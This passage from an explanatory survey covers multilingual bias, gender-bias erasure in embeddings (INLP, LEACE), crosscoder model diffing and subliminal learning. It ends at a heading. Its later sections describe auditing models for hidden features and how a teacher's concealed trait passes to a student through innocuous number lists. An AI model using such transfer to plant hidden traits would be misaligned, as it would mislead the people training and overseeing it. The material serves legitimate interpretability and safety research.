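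In Llama-4-Maverick, removing the tool cut the average plan from 4.08 actions to 3.09. Unadjusted agreement rose from 0.648 to 0.704, but after the researchers matched the new plans to the original lengths, agreement was 0.051 lower than before. They also matched the original plans to the new lengths, and counted a change on a benchmark only if both methods showed it in the same direction.

| Model | Plans that began with Translate | Unadjusted change when removed | Benchmarks where removal lowered adjusted agreement | Benchmarks where the requirement raised it |
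|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | +0.020 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.6% | +0.023 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81.3% | +0.055 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3% | +0.062 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The first column covers tasks in languages other than English, before any change to the tools. Removal lowered agreement on most benchmarks in the three models that translated most, but the overall result fell under both matching methods only in Gemma. The two methods gave opposite overall results for Llama-4 and Qwen3. Removal had essentially no effect in Sarvam.

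Initial tests on Gemma and Qwen3 suggested that requiring translation helps more when a model doesn't already translate most tasks. The researchers then recorded predictions for Llama-4 and Sarvam before testing them. The number of benchmarks that improved followed the predicted order, but the size of the improvement did not. Sarvam had the most room to change but gained much less than Gemma, perhaps because it met the requirement only 81.4% of the time.

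The order also has a simpler explanation. If every plan in another language has to begin with Translate, any two of those plans share at least one action. The requirement adds the most shared actions where plans didn't already begin that way, and removing the tool takes away the most where they did. The experiment therefore shows that translation is an important common step in these plans, but not that English helps the agents reason consistently.

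The agents' use of English was hard to change with instructions. Even when told to reason in the language of the task, Gemma and Sarvam wrote in a non-Latin script in fewer than 1% of the relevant cases. This is evidence about what models write rather than about their middle layers, because a model could have learned from examples to write its reasoning in English even if its internal concepts were equally close to every language.

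### English constructions in other languages

A preference for English can also appear in grammar. In French, people say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", while "Je joue le violoncelle" copies the English construction. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, assembled 5,583 such pairs in seven languages and tested which sentence in each pair 39 models scored as more likely, after correcting for sentence length and word frequency.

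Models chose the unnatural version more often in other languages than in English. Since models might just be worse at those languages, another test compared natural Japanese sentences with literal versions of constructions from English and five other languages. The models had more difficulty rejecting constructions from English than from the others.

One would expect this if English shaped the concepts that models use in every language, but it has other possible causes. Text on the web includes literal translations from English, which a model could imitate directly. The researchers also found their constructions in mistakes made by learners whose first language was English, so the collection may contain English patterns that are especially easy to carry over.

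### Balancing the data and tuning selected layers

Harrasse and colleagues' models performed better in English than in other languages even when each language had an equal 20% share of the training data. One reason was the tokeniser, which often split Arabic words into small fragments even though it was trained on equal amounts of each language. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words before the model could process their meaning. Further training in Arabic, Chinese or German changed a model's features most in the late layers.

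The late layers also strongly affect which language a model writes. When Harrasse and colleagues turned off one language's features in these layers and added another's, the answer in the new language became much more likely, though switching languages completely usually required further changes.

Tamo and colleagues used a similar idea to correct models that answer in the wrong language. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen-3-32B answered in the intended language 45.2% of the time when the whole prompt was in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the intended language, this fell to 8.4%, even though accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%.

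They then trained only the final layers of Qwen and Bloom, which contain 3% to 5% of the parameters. Both models answered in the intended language over 98% of the time across six languages, without losing accuracy. Training all the layers gave nearly the same result but took much more compute. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, this method changes the language of the answer but leaves any bias toward English in the middle layers intact.

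Changing the middle layers requires a different kind of training. Tamo and colleagues cite a method by Huo and colleagues (2025) that explicitly aligns a model's internal representations across layers and report that it significantly reduced the hidden bias towards English.

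## Gender in learned representations and attempts to detect and erase it

Models learn social associations from text along with grammar and facts. Research on these associations began with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Word embeddings are now mainly of historical interest, but many of the methods for measuring and removing gender associations in newer models originated in work on them.

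### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single principal component, which they called the gender direction, g, explained most of the variance in the ten differences.

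A word's cosine with g measures how strongly it is associated with women or men in the vectors. Along the simpler direction from "he" to "she", the occupations nearest the "she" end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest the "he" end were maestro, skipper and protege. Occupations' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how gender-stereotyped each occupation was.

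Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction g was 0.08. This is modest, since a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05 if word vectors pointed evenly in all directions. The order of the occupations is better evidence of a gender association than the average.

The best-known evidence comes from analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to…", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, "queen". For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…", it found "homemaker". However, the standard method never returns a word from the question, so it could not have answered "computer programmer". Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated 150 pairs of words that differed in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each pair, and at least half of them considered it stereotyped in 29 cases, such as sewing and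 carpentry, and appropriate in 72, such as queen and king.

### The word-embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to word vectors. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as flowers with pleasant words. The word-embedding association test replaces reaction times with cosines. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it computes

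s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

The effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

For example, let X be the names John and Paul, Y the names Amy and Lisa, A a set of career words and B a set of family words. Suppose s is 0.10 for John, 0.06 for Paul, −0.04 for Amy and −0.08 for Lisa. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, so they differ by 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073, so d is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.9. To test whether chance could explain the difference, researchers regroup the names at random many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

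Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on web text and found that the vectors reproduced a range of human associations. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The vectors also contained associations with race and gender. For example, men's names were more closely associated with careers than women's names were.

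d can be large even when the difference in cosines is small. If every score in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) that the test systematically overestimates bias.

### Accurate associations that still count as bias

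Some of these associations closely match reality. Caliskan told Popular Science, for its article *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, that she had compared the gender associations of 50 occupation names with American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation was 90%. The vectors therefore order the occupations roughly by their percentage of women, but the percentage itself can't be read directly from a vector.

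Word vectors capture the gender associations of occupations better than simple word counts would. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting such phrases would make nursing look like a male occupation. The word vectors still place "nurse" closer to "female" because they draw on all the other words that appear near "nurse". Embeddings can similarly learn the order of the months without using pairs of months.

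An accurate association can be a distortion, depending on the task. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students. Two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. Because the vectors associate computer science with men's names, the engine ranks John's page higher. The association may be true of computer scientists as a group, but it is not evidence of which student is more relevant to the search. The ranking also makes Mary harder to find, so it could widen the gender gap that the vectors reflect.

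Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that software should at least not amplify society's biases, in reply to the objection that word vectors merely reflect society and that people should change society instead. They accept that the associations could provide useful statistics in some applications, and a sociologist who wants to measure stereotypes in newspapers would need to keep them. The choice of standard therefore depends partly on values.

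### Removing a direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from words that are not gendered by definition. If g has length 1, the new vector is

w′ = w − (w · g)g

which they then rescaled to length 1. They left the gender component in words such as "queen", and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose that g is (1, 0), so that the first coordinate is the gender direction.

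| Word | Original vector | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Carpenter | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) | (0, −1) |
| Engineer | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) |

No word now leans towards either end of g, but the second coordinate still separates the words that used to lean towards women from those that leaned towards men.

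The method worked well by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues used. The share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on a standard set of analogies stayed at 57.0%.

### Recovering gender from the remaining vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that real word vectors behave like the two-dimensional example. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards women and the 500 that leaned most towards men in the original vectors, and used an algorithm to divide the words' vectors into two clusters without giving it the labels. The clusters matched the labels for 99.9% of the words before the gender direction was removed and for 92.5% afterwards.

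In another test, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the original gender leaning of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy using the debiased vectors, compared with 98.25% using the original ones. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Men's and women's names also kept statistically significant associations with careers and family.

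Gonen and Goldberg also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018) that trains new vectors so that most gender information ends up in one coordinate, which users can drop. The classifier recovered the original gender leaning of 96.53% of words from these vectors. Intervening during training therefore did not help when it relied on the same narrow definition of gender bias.

These tests used words with extreme leanings, which are the easiest to classify. Some of the remaining similarity is also legitimate. Nurses and caregivers both look after people, so the vectors for the two words should be similar even in a society where men and women did both jobs equally. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean towards men but are similar for other reasons. Removing everything that predicts gender would also remove much of what distinguishes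 one subject from another. But however much of the similarity is legitimate, a program that screens job applications could still learn to prefer men by using words that correlate with gender, as Gonen and Goldberg warned.

### Repeated projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove every direction that a linear classifier could use to predict gender. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender and deletes the directions it uses. Elazar and colleagues later applied the same method to BERT.

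After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing words originally associated with women from those associated with men fell from 100% to 49.3%. The gender clusters among these words almost disappeared, and the association tests were no longer significant. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove from data, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%.

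A small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover the original leaning with 85.0% accuracy. Another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure to recover gender does not show that the information is gone. Words also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original leaning and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

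*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, protected against linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed fewer of the words' neighbours. Defeating a linear classifier may therefore not take 35 rounds.

In the two-dimensional example, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0.7, 0.7), and the average of "carpenter" and "engineer" is (−0.7, −0.7). Removing the direction between these averages moves "nurse" and "carpenter" to (−0.1, 0.1) and "receptionist" and "engineer" to (0.1, −0.1). This removes the gender division but also nearly everything else, because the four words differed mostly along that direction. In 300 dimensions, removing one direction loses far less information.

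### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which finds the smallest change that hides a concept from linear classifiers. The method relies on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Doing better here means having a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the usual loss for training classifiers.

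One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as large as its loss on the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, the predictor can therefore do no better than if every input were that vector, in which case the best prediction is a constant.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change. Let δ be the difference between the averages of two groups, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If Σ is invertible, the formula for two groups simplifies to

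r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Each vector moves along δ. The distance depends on all its coordinates, because the formula uses the correlations between them to estimate how much of the vector's position is due to gender.

For instance, suppose a model represents each biography with two coordinates. The first is the sum of an occupation value (1 for a doctor, −1 for a lawyer) and a gender value (1 for a woman, −1 for a man). The second is the occupation value alone. All four combinations of occupation and gender are equally common.

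| Biography | Original | First coordinate removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, doctor | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man, doctor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, lawyer | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, lawyer | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The averages for women and men are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so simple projection sets the first coordinate to zero. This hides gender but also deletes the coordinate's information about the profession. LEACE uses the second coordinate to calculate how much of the first is due to the profession, and subtracts only the rest. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for simple projection.

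### What survives linear erasure

Gender can still be recoverable from a model's representations when women and men have the same average. Suppose a model represents female nurses as (1, 1), male nurses as (1, −1), female surgeons as (−1, −1) and male surgeons as (−1, 1), and the four groups are equally common. Women and men both average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier could identify everyone's gender, as in the exclusive-or problem.

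Gender is also easy to recover within each profession. Among the nurses alone, a linear classifier could use the second coordinate to separate women from men. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem, and in their work on classifiers they trained each round of INLP on examples from a single class, such as one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines the same weakness in LEACE when several applications share a large model's embeddings, and studies a constraint applied within each group of the task. It also analyses SPLINCE, a variant that hides a concept from linear classifiers while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the label an application needs to predict.

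Even a linear score can reveal information about a concept after successful erasure, because the guarantee concerns average loss. Suppose that everyone in one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group score 1 and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, but 90% of the time a randomly chosen member of the second group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the first. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that tests based on such rankings can therefore detect a concept that LEACE has erased.

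Some researchers have also tried to erase information that is encoded nonlinearly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the protected attribute, then moves each vector towards the network's decision boundary. This protects against classifiers like the one used in training, but others may still detect the attribute. *LEACE* cites work in which erasure designed for one family of nonlinear classifiers did not protect well against another. The paper conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the information in encrypted form.

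### Effects on decisions about people

Hiding gender from a classifier is useful only if it improves the classifier's decisions. INLP and LEACE were both tested on short online biographies, from which a linear classifier had to predict each person's profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who collected the biographies, had found that success at this task depended on the person's gender. For each profession, the *gap* is the share of women in it whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the share of men. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps over all professions.

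| Method and representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP, word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Before erasure, the gap in BERT correlated with the share of women in each profession at about 0.87 or 0.88. The classifier was therefore relatively worse at recognising women in professions with few women, an example of how an accurate statistic about a group can harm its members.

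Both methods roughly halved the gap at first. But when the LEACE researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, most of the gap returned, even though linear classifiers still could not detect gender across all professions together. A plausible reason is that gender was still detectable within individual professions. Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained their classifier, and the gap stayed small, perhaps because they had removed gender within professions. However, their classifier lost more accuracy.

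### Erasure compared with changing the data

Another approach is to edit the text instead of the representations. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, but with word vectors, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was still 0.71. INLP reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425 with the names and pronouns left in. Deleting names and pronouns leaves many other signs of gender, such as the subjects a biography mentions, which an erasure method can find from examples.

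Balancing the data is another option. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether tweets were happy or sad, using equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They varied the proportion of happy tweets in African American English and used the opposite proportion for sad tweets. The gap here is between the two dialects.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy | Accuracy after INLP | Gap | Gap after INLP |
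|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Training on balanced data still left a gap of 0.19, perhaps because the underlying model had already learned from millions of other tweets. INLP reduced the gap to 0.15 even with the most unbalanced data, but it lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points there, compared with one point on balanced data. Part of the 17-point loss was unavoidable, because dialect helps to predict mood in unbalanced data. In this experiment, balancing the data and then using INLP gave the best combination of accuracy and a small gap.

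### Erasure inside language models

Erasing a concept from one layer of a language model may not remove it from the next, because later layers can reconstruct it from the information that remains. *LEACE* therefore describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept from the input to every layer in turn. Concept scrubbing fits each edit to the activity that the edited earlier layers produce.

The researchers tested this with parts of speech rather than gender. They measured how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, so lower numbers mean better predictions. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

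| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had little effect, so the models depend heavily on what LEACE removed. SAL did much more damage when erasing the same concept, which suggests that it also destroyed other useful information. LEACE probably destroyed some too, because with part of speech erased, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only grammatical categories should be able to do at least that well.

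The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a concept appears to matter most. When the researchers erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. It had removed 360 dimensions by then, but a classifier could still partly recover part of speech. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

Part of speech affects almost every word a model writes, whereas gender matters only in some sentences. These results therefore show that internal erasure can change a language model's behaviour, but not whether erasing gender would make its answers fairer. The LEACE paper calls for tests that erase much narrower concepts and measure how the model behaves. It also suggests building erasure into training, but warns that a model might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

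### Detecting unbalanced data from inside a network

To use erasure, researchers must know which attribute to look for. Other methods inspect a trained network for signs that its training data under-represented some group. *InsideBias* (2020) found that networks trained only to recognise gender in photographs of faces responded more strongly to some ethnic groups than to others. The method flags a network if the ratio between the groups' activation levels crosses a threshold. A few images may be enough, whereas comparing error rates requires a large test set.

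Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026), in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, extended this approach to three levels of a network:

- SpaceBias examines the representation just before the final classification layer. It describes how inputs from each group lie among their neighbours and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the groups.
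- ActivationBias builds on *InsideBias*. Under-represented groups produce weaker activity in the last convolutional layers, and a Mann–Whitney test checks whether one group's values tend to be lower than another's.
- WeightBias needs no images from the groups. It trains a second network to recognise biased models from their weights alone. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes earlier work by the same group that had shown this was possible.

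Serna and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 127,000 models. Some classified gender in DiveFace, a set of 72,000 face images, and others classified handwritten digits whose colours could mislead the network. The researchers could control how biased the digit training data were. As these data approached balance, the differences inside the networks shrank smoothly and detection became less accurate.

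This gradual decline is good evidence that the methods respond to the imbalance itself, since an unrelated difference between the models would be unlikely to vary with it. But it also means a network trained on mildly unbalanced data can pass these tests. WeightBias must also be trained on many models whose bias is already known, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

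## Features that one language model has and another lacks

Tests for gender bias look for an attribute that researchers chose in advance, but a new language model may have unusual tendencies that nobody has thought to test for. *Model diffing* tries to find them by comparing the model's internal features with those of another model. It produces a list of individual features that researchers can examine, whereas measures such as CKA give one similarity score for a whole representation.

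### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a *crosscoder*. When it compares two models, a crosscoder takes their activity on the same text, x and y, and computes one set of strengths f₁, f₂, … for both. Each dictionary entry has two directions, one for each model:

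x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

y ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

If aᵢ and bᵢ are equally long, entry i is shared. If bᵢ is close to zero, the entry belongs to the first model. Researchers measure this with the relative norm

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature, 1 for a feature exclusive to the first model and 0 for one exclusive to the second.

The standard crosscoder favours shared features because training minimises the two models' combined reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models represent would remove 4 units of error from each, or 8 in total, while a concept that only one model represents would remove 6. Training would add the shared concept, even though the exclusive one would reduce the error in its own model more. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) also reports that the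 exclusive features that do appear tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) to look for features that one model has and another lacks. The DFC reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes those entries' directions in the other model at zero. A reserved entry therefore doesn't need to be useful to both models. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

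Earlier crosscoder studies compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Comparing unrelated models is harder because their tokenisers split text differently. If one tokeniser keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method pairs the first model's activations at "1989" with the second model's at "9". It also excludes any activation vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Qwen produced vectors up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, where massive activations usually occur.

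### A test with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken began with artificial data. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and divided them between two imaginary models, with 51 exclusive to each and the rest shared. To imitate a difference in architecture, they transformed all of the second model's directions with a random linear map and a shift. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's dictionary entries had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

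The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably true for real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these extra false positives because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

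The design is likely to produce some false positives, because the researchers decide how many entries to reserve before they know how many exclusive concepts exist, and training uses the reserved entries for whatever reduces the error. The number of "exclusive" features is therefore a poor measure of how different two models are.

### Qwen and Llama

The main comparison was between Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism.

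To test what a feature does, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the party-alignment direction made it write something like propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Adding the American exceptionalism direction turned Llama's balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers to 30 prompts for each feature. Steering changed the ratings strongly for the model that had the feature and hardly at all for the one that lacked it.

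The researchers also checked exclusivity with a method that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activity to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the political features scored 5, the maximum.

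Some features with perfect scores seem much less likely to be exclusive to one model. A random sample includes features for descriptions of hiking trails in Llama, and for leap-year calculations and the web framework Django in Qwen. Both models can presumably write about hiking. In one published example, a direction that made Llama write about floating islands was mapped into Qwen, where it produced repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen may have no matching direction, or the map may have translated the direction badly.

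Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity applies to how a model represents information, not to which information it contains. Llama may contain detailed information about the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

No one has measured the false positive rate for the real models, but the contents of the reserved entries suggest that it is high. Of the 6,553 entries reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and had a description that fitted them well. Claude flagged 251 of these in Qwen and 351 in Llama as potentially important. Most of the flagged entries concerned general safety topics, and several topics appeared in both lists. Both models, for example, had an "exclusive" feature for hacking techniques. The researchers speculate that the two models may handle such topics through different internal mechanisms.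 The crosscoder might also have used two entries for one shared concept. The researchers recommend the method only for finding candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

### Where an exclusive feature comes from

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, tokeniser, pretraining data and later training, so the comparison can't show which of these produced a feature. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, also says in its account of the method that the features could reflect deliberate decisions by the developers or arise unintentionally from the data.

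Architecture is an unlikely source of the political features' content, since nothing in a transformer's design refers to Taiwan. It could still affect whether a topic has its own direction in a model. A model could plausibly learn the party's narratives from Chinese media text in its pretraining data or from later fine-tuning on approved answers.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, doesn't settle the question. It found another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model from a Qwen3 model, so the feature may have the same origin in both. In GPT-OSS-20B, it found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. Later training seems the likelier cause of this feature, because such refusals are rare in web text.

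Researchers could separate the causes by looking for the party-alignment feature in a version of Qwen that has only been pretrained. If the feature were already there and steering had the same effect, pretraining would be enough to explain it. However, the DFC had trouble in preliminary comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers could test the role of pretraining data by training the same architecture on two collections of text, and the role of architecture by training two architectures on the same text.

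All these comparisons need a control pair of models that differ only in their random starting weights. If a DFC also found thousands of "exclusive" features in that pair, the random starting weights alone could explain most of the features that separate Qwen from Llama.

### How stable the features are

Differences also come from the dictionary itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed that set the autoencoders' starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 entries and were trained on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The problem appeared in several layers of three language models. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity, but not a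 complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active entries were also more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest entries for each input. The DFC uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and its dictionary is about the same size.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs, three with different seeds and two with smaller reserved parts. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, the foreign lending feature in three, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan features in only two. The broad party-alignment feature is therefore much better supported than the narrower ones. Because the runs differed, a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

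A convincing description is also weak evidence that the model learned the feature. The DFC study counts a feature as interpretable if a language model can use its description to tell texts that activate it from randomly chosen ones, with at least 80% accuracy on 20 texts. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated interpretability scores do not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that appears to represent Taiwan in a network that has learned nothing about Taiwan, so steering is a better test.

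### How a sparsity penalty can hide a shared feature

The standard crosscoder prefers shared features, but the exclusive ones it finds still may not be genuine. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. They found that the usual L1 sparsity penalty could make a feature that both models have look exclusive to one.

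A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Its relative norm should be 1/1.4, or 0.71, which the DFC study's artificial test would classify as shared. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the amount a of the concept to reconstruct by minimising

(s − a)² + 0.8a

where s is the concept's true size and 0.8a is the penalty. The best choice is s − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder reconstructs 0.6 of the concept in the chat model and none in the base model. The relative norm becomes 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

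The L1 penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept with one shared entry or two exclusive ones. If the concept has size 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 either way. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active entries, so a duplicate takes a place that another feature could have had. It also doesn't shrink the entries it keeps. Minder and colleagues found that switching to BatchTopK substantially reduced the errors and revealed more features that were genuinely specific to chat, including several for different kinds of refusal. The hacking features in both of the DFC's reserved parts suggest that BatchTopK doesn't prevent all duplicates.

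### Subliminal learning

Experiments on *subliminal learning* give evidence of model-specific encoding without using a dictionary. Cloud and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some experiments, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

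Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation uses the mathematics of gradient descent. Let the student have weights w and the teacher w + d, where d is a small change that produces the love of cats. On any input, the change alters the teacher's output by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student learns to match the teacher's output by reducing the squared difference, its weights move by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this movement with d is proportional to

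dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher even when the input has nothing to do with cats. A student with unrelated weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activity, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. The same direction could represent something quite different in an unrelated model.

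### Transfer between different models

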